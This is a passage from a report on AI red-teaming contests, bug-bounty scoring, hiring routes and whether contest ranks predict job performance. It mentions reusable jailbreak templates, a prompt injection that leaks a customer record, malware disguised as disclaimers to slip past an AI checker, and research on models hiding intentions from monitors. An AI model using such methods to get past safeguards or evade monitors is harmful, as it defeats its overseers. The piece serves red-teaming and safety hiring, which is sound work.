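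The two contests probably differ more in design than in the people who entered. One contestant can score 50 times as much as another active one when there are hundreds of combinations of model and scenario, but not when there are only eleven puzzles with fixed solutions. Organisers need some challenges that almost nobody solves to find the very best contestants, and easier ones to find out whether newcomers have learned the basics.

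### What else moves a rank

A good attack can often score repeatedly with minor changes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template in which a contestant only had to replace the harmful request. It worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% to 50% of those tested on four other models. If these rates hold for all 44 scenarios, the template could have earned about 96 breaks, a tenth of the winning total.

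Attacks transfer better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round, so a contestant can save time by breaking the hardest model first and then trying the same attack on the rest. This is a sensible strategy, but breaks on the weaker models then add little evidence of skill.

Organisers find it hard to prove that participants copied from other people. Researchers searched for near-identical attacks in the contest on hidden attacks and found five groups of them that worked across several scenarios. Four groups each came from one person. The fifth had 19 attacks from nine people, who may have copied each other or may all have known the same trick beforehand. Gray Swan gave each participant in this contest different code names for the models, so a tip about which code name was easy to break would have been useless to anyone else.

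Lenient judges help the people who submit most. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed attacks, the persistent contestant with 4,850 failures would gain about 49 false breaks, and the skilled one with 400 failures would gain four. Appeals don't correct this, because contestants have no reason to appeal successes they didn't earn. In the contest on hidden attacks, the organisers chose the AI judge's passing score from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data.

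GSMA reduced the risk of judging errors by having three judges vote on each task. If each judge independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But judges often find the same cases difficult, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The method also triples the judging work.

A second account can help a competitor even though it splits their breaks between two accounts. They could experiment with it and then enter only the polished attacks under their main name, which would improve their speed and success rate there. They could also claim a newcomer's prize twice. Gray Swan therefore allows one registration per person.

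Many hacking contests rank teams, and a team's rank doesn't show who solved which challenges. A team can also divide the challenges by speciality, so it may do better than any member could alone. Someone who cites a team result should say which challenges they solved themselves.

Contest rules on AI assistance have changed quickly. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan required contestants to write all their submissions by hand. Clovis Mint nevertheless told Croft that Claude had written one of his prompts, which was more than 4,000 words long. Gray Swan published the interview on its site, so it evidently didn't object. By August 2025, the rules of *Proving Ground* explicitly let contestants use AI to help write attacks, provided they sent every message themselves. For the Arena's relaunch in October 2026, Kahn reports, a human has to operate each agent under test. This is mainly a safety measure,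 but it should also stop anyone from climbing the leaderboard by leaving an agent to run unattended.

### AI agents in hacking contests

A contest that allows AI agents may rank the software instead of the person who entered it. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe how their agent, CAI, performed that year in five capture-the-flag contests, where solving a puzzle reveals a secret string that proves the solution. The puzzles involved ordinary hacking, such as breaking encryption and analysing programs, not jailbreaking chatbots.

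| Contest | Teams | CAI's best rank | CAI's final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT | More than 1,200 | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 1 | 1 |

CAI's final ranks understate what it could do, because its makers often ran it for only part of a contest. It competed for only three of the 72 hours of Cyber Apocalypse and joined Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64. In the Dragos contest on industrial systems, it was the first to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team, and it led for a while around the seventh hour. Its makers paused it halfway through, and five human teams finished ahead of it.

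CAI's only first place in a final ranking was at Neurogrid, where it solved 41 of 45 challenges and won $50,000 against other AI teams. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells access to CAI's core model, and they sometimes overstate their results. For example, they write that CAI reached in 64 minutes a score that took human teams at Neurogrid more than 24 hours. But Neurogrid had no human teams, and by the researchers' own account the slower competitor was another AI.

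The researchers conclude that contests of this type are obsolete as a measure of human skill. CAI's results support a narrower claim, that when an agent can solve most of the puzzles in a few hours, a contestant's score may mainly reflect which agent they used and how much computing they paid for. Agents have become much more capable since 2025. The final puzzles may still be informative, since CAI failed on some of the hardest ones. The researchers recommend contests in which teams defend their own systems while attacking those of others, because the opponents adapt.

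Rankings based on speed are especially vulnerable to automation. In AI vs Humans, several AI teams finished with about 15,900 points, and CAI came first among them because it found its last solution 30 minutes before the next team did. Jailbreaking contests that break ties by speed have the same problem if they can't enforce their limits on automation.

### Scores on bug-bounty platforms

Bug-bounty platforms rank people on years of reports and can deduct points for bad ones. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's public bounty, starts everyone at 100 points. According to its *Reputation*, a researcher gains or loses points when a report is closed and gains more if it earns a bounty.

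| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid report | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that was not yet public | +2 |
| Informative report that needs no action | 0 |
| Report that does not apply, or duplicate of a public one | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the program's average | +50 |
| Other bounty above the average | +25 |
| Bounty up to one standard deviation below the average | +15 |
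| Smaller bounty | +10 |

The standard deviation measures how widely a program's bounties vary. If they average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $600, a bounty of $1,600 earns 50 points and one of $300 earns 10. Each bounty is compared only with others from the same program, so a $1,600 bounty could earn fewer points at a company that pays more. This stops people from gaining reputation merely by working for rich companies. A program's first ten bounties each earn 10 points until HackerOne has enough data to recalculate the points.

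Reputation still rewards volume. One valid report with a top bounty earns 57 points, while four with small bounties together earn 68. HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity" and introduced two averages to correct this.

HackerOne's Signal is the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and measures how often someone's reports are valid. Eight valid reports at 7 points each and two that don't apply at −5 each give a Signal of 4.6. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50, and measures how serious the findings are. HackerOne calculates each average only after more than three closed reports or bounties, and leaves duplicates out of both. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice and Bob both have 141 reputation points, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of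 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5. Alice's next report is therefore more likely to be valid and important.

Signal ignores severity, so a person who reports only trivial but valid flaws can get the maximum score of 7. It also discourages people from sending reports they are unsure about. If a rejected report counts as −5, someone with a Signal of 6 will, on average, lower it by sending a report that has less than a 92% chance of being valid. Someone who only wanted to protect that score would therefore not report a flaw they were 80% sure of, even though the company would want to hear about it. HackerOne has reduced this problem by no longer penalising reports classed as "informative".

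Some programs use Signal to decide who may submit reports. *HackerOne Signal Requirement* sets a minimum of 1.0 for Node.js, a widely used programming tool, though newcomers may submit a limited number of reports and people below the threshold can contact the security team another way. If a person lost five points for each bad report, a Signal of 1.0 means that half of their reports were valid. The minimum seems a reasonable defense against people who submit whatever a language model produces.

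HackerOne has also combined the three scores in its *90 Day Leaderboard*, which multiplies recent reputation by a person's percentile ranks for Signal and Impact, according to documentation that may be out of date. Someone with 300 points who is in the 90th percentile for Signal and the 50th for Impact gets 300 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 135. Someone with 200 points who is in the 90th percentile for both gets 162 and ranks higher. Because the scores are multiplied, submitting many reports can't easily make up for poor quality.

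Another platform, HackenProof, awards fixed points by severity. Its *Points Guide* lists 10 points for a resolved report of a low-severity flaw, 30 for medium, 50 for high and 100 for critical, plus a separate score for bounties. Fixed points are easier to understand than a comparison of each bounty with an average, but they depend on companies rating severity consistently.

Collaborating can raise a researcher's reputation on HackerOne because each collaborator on a valid report gets the full seven points, although they share the points for the bounty. Two researchers who list each other on every report would each earn seven points for the other's valid reports as well as their own. HackerOne's scores also combine reports of every kind of flaw, so a researcher with an excellent Signal may never have attacked a language model.

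## How employers find and hire from these communities

Employers notice outsiders who rank well in contests or have a record of accepted bug reports. Some make offers directly to contest winners. Others invite good competitors to private tests, keep lists of vetted contractors, advertise jobs and give applicants a practical test, or take people on through fellowships.

### Offers to contest winners

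In March 2025, the AI security company Pangea ran a prompt-injection contest. Joey Melo, a security tester, won by getting a language model to give him a password. By August, Pangea had hired him as an AI red-teaming specialist, according to IT Brew (2025).

Hiring through contests makes sense for employers because they can watch many people do a version of the job before paying anyone a salary, and the contest is also good publicity. The drawback for contestants is that a contest has only one winner and a handful of runners-up.

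Gray Swan has linked contest results to jobs since its first contest, when it promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships (Dziemian, 2024, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). The spring 2025 challenge offered its top ten fast-tracked interviews. Both offers move successful contestants up the queue, but the employer can still turn down someone who interviews badly.

By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors directly from the Arena, as well as interns and "multiple" full-time employees. In another post that month, it wrote that it had connected "dozens" of participants to contracts and jobs. The larger number may include work for other companies. Gray Swan did not say how long the contracts lasted or how much they paid.

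The Arena's home page, Gray Swan's *Break AI. Win Prizes. Get Discovered*, reported more than 6,600 members when total rewards stood at about $350,000, which dates the membership figure to roughly the same time. Ten contractors is one in 660 members, and two dozen people in work of any kind would be one in 275. Among the almost 2,000 people who entered the spring 2025 challenge, ten contractors is one in 200. The odds are better for people who want a job, since many members don't.

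Gray Swan benefits from advertising this route whether or not it hires anyone. It sells AI developers access to its network of testers, and newcomers hoping for a job enlarge that network and supply more attacks. The company promotes its weekly challenges as a way to build a track record that "gets you hired". Gray Swan also lists a press release for its October 2026 relaunch, with a headline about finding "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". The company itself has only about 50 staff. Its hiring figures may well be accurate, but the promise of a job is best read as advertising.

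### Private tests and contractor networks

Good competitors more often get contract work for Gray Swan's clients than a salaried job. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* describes the process. The company first agrees with the client on what to test and which risks matter most. It then picks testers from the Arena's top performers, based on "demonstrated results, not resumes", and they attack the client's system by hand. The client receives an executive summary, a prioritized list of fixes, and the evidence. For regulated or high-risk fields, Gray Swan adds testers who know the subject, so a lower-ranked contestant who is also a nurse or an accountant may have an advantage there.

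In October 2026, Gray Swan made this route more formal with a relaunched Arena, which offers training certificates and can lead to invitations for top performers to work on real tests. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, described it to Kahn as "a more gradual almost educational path". Participants can show a certificate to any employer. An invitation covers only Gray Swan's client work, but it is worth more because it leads to paid experience.

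The private jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI are another route to a red-teaming job. The developer's staff get to know the people who send them good work, though the programs themselves don't offer jobs.

Some networks recruit for knowledge that contests don't measure. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Siva Kumar explains that Microsoft is separately building a network of specialists for tests that require knowledge of a language, culture or technical field its own staff don't know well. Someone fluent in a language few testers know may therefore have a good chance of joining.

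Syntony's Trusted Red Team Network offers project-based work. The work combines security testing with policy and forecasting, according to its listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a job site for people who want to work on major world problems. Members turn their findings into evidence for decisions about governing AI systems, so writing ability presumably matters a lot.

OpenAI invited outside experts to apply to its Red Teaming Network in 2023. The clearest opening for outsiders in 2026 is its Bio Bounty. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to lead its biology red-teaming, develop the bounty and identify outside experts to work with. A biologist who wants to test OpenAI's models may therefore do better by becoming known among biosafety specialists than by ranking high on a general leaderboard.

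Governments hire some red-teamers themselves but get much of the work done through other organisations. CAISI, the US institute, got contest data by working with Gray Swan, without having to employ the contestants. According to its page *AI Security & Red-Teaming*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI works with the UK institute and leads a consortium that is building tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU AI Office. People who want to do government testing may therefore find openings at such contractors as well as at the institutes. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board carried a call for expressions of interest from a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team in London, presumably the one at the UK institute. Such calls let people leave their details before a specific post opens.

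### Open applications with a practical test

People who aren't well known in these communities can still apply for advertised work. In November 2025, Trajectory Labs asked applicants for a contract to fill in a short form, complete a practical challenge and attend a 30-minute interview, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The challenge lets unknown applicants show what they can do, and it takes the company less time than interviewing everyone.

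A salaried post takes longer to get. For its Red Team Engineer job, Gray Swan asks for a résumé, a link to a portfolio and answers to some questions, and promises a reply within ten days. According to a version of the advertisement on the job site Remotive, the next steps are a 15-minute online exercise and a 30-minute call. Candidates then have a 90-minute technical interview, in which they write code live, using AI for some tasks but not others. After another hour on experience and culture, Gray Swan contacts three to five references.

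Gray Swan tells newcomers to its weekly challenges that they needn't "code like a pro", but applicants for this job probably do need to. The advertisement on the startup job site Wellfound lists coding experience as a bonus, while the Remotive version lists it as a requirement. The Remotive version is probably closer to the truth, since the hiring process includes a 90-minute live coding interview.

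| Job | Tasks | Evidence | Contract | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Red Team Engineer | Design contests, test clients' systems, write reports | A year or more in AI red-teaming or related research; portfolio; coding interview | Full-time, remote | $110,000–$185,000 or $110,000–$290,000, depending on the version |
| 10a Labs, AI Red Teamer, Cyber | Assess AI systems and their infrastructure, devise attacks, recommend fixes | None listed | Full-time, remote in the US | $100,000–$120,000 |
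| Trajectory Labs, AI Red Teamer | Attack a leading developer's unreleased products | Practical challenge and short interview | Two months, full-time, remote | $50–$80 an hour |
| Syntony, Trusted Red Team Network | Assess AI systems and explain the findings to decision-makers | None listed | By the project, remote | None listed |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Automated Red Teaming | Build systems that find failures continuously | Ability to think like an attacker and set priorities; related research a plus | Staff, San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 |
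| OpenAI, Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | Lead biology testing and manage the bio bounty | At least eight years' work on weapons-related risks | Staff, US, hybrid or remote | $158,000–$320,000 |

Trajectory Labs' contract lasted two months, or about 350 hours, so it paid between $17,500 and $28,000 in total. The same hourly rate would come to between $100,000 and $160,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours, but a contractor has to find a new contract when one ends and may go unpaid in between.

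Another Trajectory Labs contract, for a stealth-mode security startup, required at least 30 hours a week. The ideal candidate in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *AI Red Teamer* has a track record of successful jailbreaks. A public competition profile is useful evidence for this kind of job, but it would help much less with the biosafety post, which requires eight years of experience and so rules out nearly every hobbyist.

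The best-paid job in the table involves the least writing of prompts by hand. OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* advertises a post on the team that studies the most severe risks from AI. The researcher builds systems that search for jailbreaks, for ways to extract dangerous biological information and for ways models could hide their intentions from monitors that read their reasoning. The salary range starts at $295,000, which is above the top of Gray Swan's higher range. Teal's copy of the advertisement lists experience of red-teaming or security research only as nice to have. OpenAI puts more weight on the ability to turn untidy findings into decisions about what to fix first.

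Applicants should check these details with the employer. The Opportunities Board uses AI to write its summaries and asks readers to report inconsistencies. For example, it labels the Trajectory Labs job both a contest and a part-time role but describes it as full-time. Gray Swan's advertisement on Wellfound says at the top that visa sponsorship is not available, but further down it says that exceptional candidates can get it.

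### Fellowships

A fellowship suits someone who can attack models but hasn't yet shown they can do research. Typically, the fellow works on a project with an experienced adviser and produces a paper or software that an employer can examine.

Valen Tagliabue, the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge, was a fellow of the Future Impact Group in 2025. He and his project's adviser developed the hypotheses for *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a study of how to test whether a model has preferences that matter for its welfare. Tagliabue designed the core of the experiments, ran them and wrote most of the first draft. The paper gives employers evidence of skills that leaderboards don't measure, such as planning a study and writing it up, although it isn't about red-teaming.

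Some programs focus on security. The Opportunities Board has listed a frontier AI security residency at ERA in Cambridge, England, and an associate AI security residency at the research organisation RAND in Washington. Someone who already has several good contest results is probably better off choosing a security fellowship than another contest.

### Five careers

Tagliabue has the best-documented career of this kind. He had a background in psychology when he started red-teaming in 2023, and he won HackAPrompt that year. HackAPrompt's *Hack AI. Win Money* now describes him as a full-time AI red-teaming researcher who helps leading developers make their models safer. His career is good evidence that someone can enter the field without a computing degree.

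HackAPrompt is using his story to attract contestants, however, and some details vary between accounts. The site credits him with first place, while Learn Prompting, a training company run by the same people, describes him as part of the winning team. HackAPrompt says he won more than $23,000 in Anthropic's competition, but HackerOne's account of the public challenge puts his prize at $10,000. The rest may have come from other rounds, or one of the figures may be wrong. Even if HackAPrompt's total of more than $28,000 is right, he couldn't have lived on prizes over the roughly two years they cover.

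Melo went from contest to job in at most five months. He now attacks models, studies what they produce and works out how criminals could take advantage. For example, he showed that attackers could get malicious code past an AI malware checker by disguising it as legal disclaimers. As this finding illustrates, a professional has to work out who could be harmed by a weakness and how, whereas a contestant only has to get the password.

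In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* (September 2024), Ayla Croft describes attacking 25 models in Gray Swan's first championship while the electricity kept failing in Puerto Rico. Croft later wrote technical articles for Gray Swan, including one on a contest in which people used images to achieve 14,448 jailbreaks. The articles don't make clear whether Croft joined the staff or worked freelance, but they show that a company may want a competitor who can explain attacks as well as carry them out.

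Joseph Thacker came from bug bounties and has submitted more than 1,000 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Learn Prompting describes him as a solo founder, and he teaches on its course. For someone like him, a reputation brings customers and teaching work, and a salaried job may not be the goal.

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, has remained a hobbyist. He began jailbreaking models because he found it funny to see them fail. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, he competed in more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and made $10,000. That is at most $10 per challenge, or $20 an hour if each took him half an hour, which is much less than a security engineer's salary. He now thinks the work is important, and his day job means he doesn't have to rely on the income.

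These five people are not a representative sample. Training companies and contest organisers like to publicise their winners, and journalists prefer people with a good story. HackAPrompt claims more than 30,000 competitors, but its home page profiles only one of them, Tagliabue. If 1,000 equally talented people entered a contest and luck alone decided which five got jobs, those five could still convincingly credit practice and determination. To know how well the route works, someone would have to follow everyone who started at the same time, including those who gave up after a month.

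### Courses and certificates

The most substantial course is probably the AI Red Teamer path, which the hacking-practice site Hack The Box developed with Google. 0xhackerfren, in *Hack The Box Academy*, describes 12 modules for security professionals who want to specialise in AI. They cover much more than most jailbreaking contests do, starting with machine learning basics and going on to prompt injection, attacks that extract private training data, inputs that fool classifiers, and weaknesses in the software around a model.

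Google's red team presented the path at the DEF CON convention in 2025 as a way to help people enter the field, according to HackerOne. Learners seem to like it. 0xhackerfren considers it one of the best courses on the subject, and ch3ngo, in *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*, found it the best value for money after comparing several courses, many of them much more expensive. Both reviews are useful evidence about the quality of the teaching, but not about whether employers value the path, and people who review a long course are more likely to have enjoyed it.

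Learn Prompting charges $999 for an on-demand course of 15 sessions that includes its AIRTP+ certificate, according to a version of its course page. Candidates must pass a practical exam designed by the team behind HackAPrompt, so the certificate is better evidence of skill than proof of attendance. In *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, Learn Prompting also promises that the badge will show recruiters its holder is "in the top 1%" of experts in the field. Passing an exam can't guarantee that rank, which depends on how many people pass and how good everyone else is. The company also promises exclusive job postings and inside leads, which are hard for a buyer to check in advance.

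Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs want experience, a portfolio or success in a practical test, and neither lists a certificate among its requirements. A course is therefore worth paying for if it teaches something the learner needs, such as the programming and machine learning that a technical interview may cover. Someone who has never attacked a model should first try the free options, such as Gray Swan's weekly challenges. Past challenges remain available, so a beginner can find out in a few evenings whether they enjoy the work.

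### What people are hired for when machines run the routine tests

Companies can now do much of their basic testing without hiring anyone. OpenAI's developer guide, *Red teaming*, covers the company's red-teaming service for businesses and recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates test attacks and helps developers inspect how their system responds. Developers can rerun these tests after every change to a product, which would be tedious and expensive by hand.

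AI agents have also become good at harder work. In December 2025, Gray Swan announced the results of a study with Stanford in which agents built for penetration testing outperformed most of the human professionals in a real-world test, at a fraction of the cost.

The study is about breaking into computer systems, so it doesn't show that agents were equally good at jailbreaking models. Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker, Shade, and benefits if clients believe that such tools work. Still, penetration testing is skilled, well-paid work, and agents have improved a lot since 2025. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which attacks models directly, suggests that automated attackers are getting better at jailbreaking too.

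If a test that used to take 40 hours of human work now takes four hours of checking an agent's results, companies would have to run ten times as many tests to keep demand for human hours the same. They may well run more now that testing is cheaper, since many companies that put agents into their products could never have afforded a full manual test. But a tenfold increase is a lot to expect, and the four hours of checking will probably shrink too.

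The remaining work also requires more than knowing how to get forbidden text out of a model. Someone has to build and improve the automated attackers, a job for which OpenAI pays up to $445,000. Someone also has to decide what the agents should attack and whether a reported success is real. Gray Swan's engineers design realistic scenarios and verify breaks, and OpenAI's biosafety specialist helps judge whether an alarming answer would help someone make a weapon.

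People may keep an advantage in finding new kinds of attack. Gray Swan still sells manual testing to developers that have already run automated tests, arguing that people notice cultural details and unexpected combinations that some tools miss. There is some independent support for this from FAR.AI, which found that experts can discover far more universal jailbreaks for some models. But an expert's best ideas don't stay exclusive for long, because developers can add them to the next automated attacker.

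Automation threatens beginners most. A junior tester could learn the job by running known attacks against a new product and recording the results, but this simple, useful work is also the easiest to automate. The experts of 2026 learned by attacking weak models by hand, while newcomers will have to learn on practice platforms, mostly without pay, and will probably need to know how to direct an automated attacker before anyone hires them.

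## Whether competition results predict good professional work

An employer who invites a contest's top contestants to interview expects people who do well in contests to do well in the job too. Predictive validity, the correlation between a score at selection and later job performance, measures how well such expectations hold. A correlation of 0 means the score is useless for predicting performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. No single selection method averages above about 0.5.

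No published study seems to link bug-bounty records or capture-the-flag scores to later job performance. The papers on jailbreaking contests by Gray Swan, HackerOne and others analyse the attacks but don't track how contestants later perform in jobs, so they don't show whether jailbreak rankings predict performance either.

A good study would record every applicant's contest rank, hire people without looking at it, and have managers who don't know the ranks rate the work of those hired a year later. Even Gray Swan would struggle to do this. With a dozen contractors, for example, the correlation between contest rank and work rating would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. For now, the evidence has to come from comparing contests with the job and from research on similar kinds of hiring.

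### What contests test and what the job requires

Suppose hidden text on a web page gets a company's agent to leak a customer record. In a contest that counts breaks, the contestant scores and moves on. A professional tester still has to find out whether the attack works half the time or once in 500 attempts, and how much harm the leak could do. The tester then writes instructions that an engineer can follow, and may have to attack the repaired agent too. Someone also had to decide beforehand that leaks of customer records were worth testing for.

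| Part of the job | Contest that counts breaks | Capture-the-flag contest | Contest that judges reports | Public bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose what to test | A little | No | Yes | Within the scope |
| Measure how often it fails | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Judge severity | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Make it reproducible | No | No | Yes | Yes |
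| Write it up | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help to fix it | No | Only if teams also build defenses | A little | Sometimes |

Private jailbreak bounties test persistence and breadth, because one method has to work on every question. But the developer chooses the questions, so participants get no practice deciding what matters.

The 2024 contest at DEF CON most resembled paid red-teaming. The grand-prize winner, whose account CSET published, first tried to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions. This worked, but the winner had to read every answer closely to check that it was wrong. The winner then asked about nonexistent laws, which made grading easier because any summary of one had to be invented. Designing a test with answers that are easy to grade is a valuable professional skill, but a leaderboard that counts breaks doesn't measure it.

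Counting breaks could not settle a question about severity raised in the same contest. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions in general but only 90% of those about left-handed people, should its developer have to disclose the difference? The winner also concluded that properly testing a model's legal advice would take a panel of lawyers. A contest winner without legal training might not notice which wrong answers would hurt a client.

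A bug-bounty record covers more of the job than a contest rank does. HackerOne's *Using Bug Bounty Talent Pools to Attract and Maintain Top Talent* says companies that work closely with researchers in their bounty programs can judge the researchers' communication as well as their findings. Its example is Peter Yaworski, who moved from a government role to a security job at the online shopping company Shopify after studying Shopify's public bounty reports. The argument is sensible, but HackerOne sells bounty programs, and one success doesn't show how often such hires work out.

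### How rare the skill of jailbreaking is

Contest results are useful for hiring only if the skill they measure is fairly rare. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well ordinary people could jailbreak GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They used social media and word of mouth to recruit 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers balanced the sample evenly between "novices", who rated themselves 5 or lower, and "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

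Every participant tried to get the model to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. The researchers scored the model's answers by hand and compared each person's best score and total score.

Experts were more likely than novices to get one of the top two scores, and their total scores were generally higher. Some novices failed every time. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. None of these requests worked. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

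The results show that novices often succeeded but that expertise helped, although the abstract says users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". It's hard to say how much expertise helped, because people who rate themselves highly may be confident rather than skilled. They may also keep trying for longer, and the study had no time limit.

This 2024 result comes from a model that was easy to jailbreak by today's standards, and it shows that getting a forbidden answer out of a weakly defended model was not a rare skill. Success against today's models is a better way to tell candidates apart. In Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, only about a quarter of participants scored a break. An employer should therefore ask which models a candidate broke and how many other people broke them.

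The novices' one advantage was that their prompts were more varied. Most experts imitated known jailbreaks and often reused the same keywords. Some novices invented a kind of pretext that the researchers had not found in the 448 published jailbreaks they had collected, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once. A company that hires only from the top of one leaderboard may therefore hire people who all know the same tricks.

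### What research on hiring suggests

A jailbreaking contest resembles a work-sample test, in which candidates do part of the job and assessors score the result. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the average correlation between work-sample scores and job performance at 0.54, the highest of any single method in their summary. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.33.

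| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of these estimates fell because researchers had previously overcorrected for range restriction. An employer can measure the job performance only of people it hired, and if it hired those with high test scores, their scores will vary less than those of all applicants. This makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same four researchers, explains that earlier work took the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants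 and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have, and the adjustment was much too large.

Critics reply that range restriction can also matter in studies of existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only when the test is very similar to the method the employer originally used to select staff and the employer hired at most about one in ten applicants. They think few studies meet both conditions. A company that recruits only the top ten from a leaderboard of thousands might well meet them, so a later study of its recruits could greatly understate how useful contest rank was.

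Work samples have lower validity than structured interviews on average, but their validity is fairly consistent. The researchers estimate that it is above 0.21 in about 90% of settings, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews.

These estimates give a rough idea of how well contests might predict job performance. Measures of job-specific skills tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits, which is encouraging for contests. But a contest that counts breaks tests only one part of the job, and contestants put in very different numbers of hours, so a validity of 0.33 is probably optimistic for a contest rank.

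The low figure for years of experience also matters to outsiders, because an employer who requires a certain number of years in the field may be turning good people away for very little benefit.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) describes how the Swedish armed forces gave 62 conscripts a three-hour written security test and used the results to help choose 30 of them to train as cyber soldiers. Among the 27 who finished, test scores had a correlation of 0.52 with course marks. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.75.

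The reasoning part of the test predicted course marks well (a correlation of 0.61), but the computer knowledge part hardly did (0.12). Course marks are not job performance, and the researchers suggest that knowledge may do better at predicting supervisors' ratings.

A 2019 study by Dreibelbis, which the Swedish researchers cite, provides some evidence against that suggestion. It compared various measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in security jobs. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings, while conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.30 and an orientation towards learning 0.32. People without technical knowledge rarely get such jobs, so the study doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Among those hired, differences in knowledge may matter less than whether someone is careful and keeps learning. A contest rank may reflect persistence, but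 it gives little idea of whether someone will check the results before sending them to a client.

Researchers studying hacking contests have mostly asked whether they attract people to the security field. In *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants*, Bashir, Wee and colleagues (2017) surveyed 588 participants in Cybersecurity Awareness Week, a large annual competition run by New York University. Those with more confidence in their abilities and more interest in investigative work were more likely to choose a security career afterwards.

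Wee, Bashir and Memon, in *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, surveyed another 195 participants, 88 of whom had security jobs. Participants who were more confident in their security skills reported higher contest scores (a correlation of 0.24), and the more confident workers were more satisfied with their jobs (0.32). The researchers also asked the 88 workers how well they fitted in at work, but not how well they did their jobs, so neither result shows that high scorers were better employees.

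Finalists were slightly more likely than other participants to say the competition had been a major influence on their career. *The Cybersecurity Competition Experience* (2016), by the same researchers, reports that 89 security workers, perhaps many of them the same people, said the contest had taught them useful skills, especially in analysing programs. This is some evidence that contests are good training, but the survey left out contestants who never got a security job, and they might have been less enthusiastic.

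### Programming contests at Google

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), the claim came from a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to find which employee features predicted good performance. Norvig suggested that contest winners were used to finding a quick solution and moving on, which isn't always what a job needs.

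Norvig later took the claim back, although his explanation for it had sounded convincing. In a comment that a reader quoted under a post by Arpa, a competitive programmer, he said that the first data set was small and that "after gathering more data, the correlation went away". He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can make up a story about them.

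The same story may be true of some red-teamers who race through contests and never document anything, but it needs evidence. Google's data also don't prove that contests are useless for hiring, because the model covered only people Google had already hired.

Under Arpa's post, a 2014 world champion turned software engineer argued that contest winners usually lose their bad coding habits quickly once they work with other people's code. The most useful algorithm in his first job was binary search, which beginners learn, so he had little direct use for most of the advanced algorithms he had practised. He also thought that large companies need fast people for experiments and careful people for maintenance. A red team could divide its work similarly, with a fast contestant exploring a new model while a colleague measures the failures.

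Norvig described another such result in an interview for *Coders at Work*, quoted in *Interviewing* (2010). Among people Google had hired, one of the best signs of future success was having received the worst possible score in one of their interviews. This is presumably because someone with such a score needed exceptional strengths elsewhere to be hired.

### How hiring can hide the value of a contest rank

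The same effect can make contest rank look useless even when it helps predict job performance. Suppose nine people apply for a red-teaming job. Each has two scores from 1 to 3, one for contests and one for other skills, such as measuring and reporting failures. Every combination of scores occurs once. Performance in the job equals the contest score plus twice the other score.
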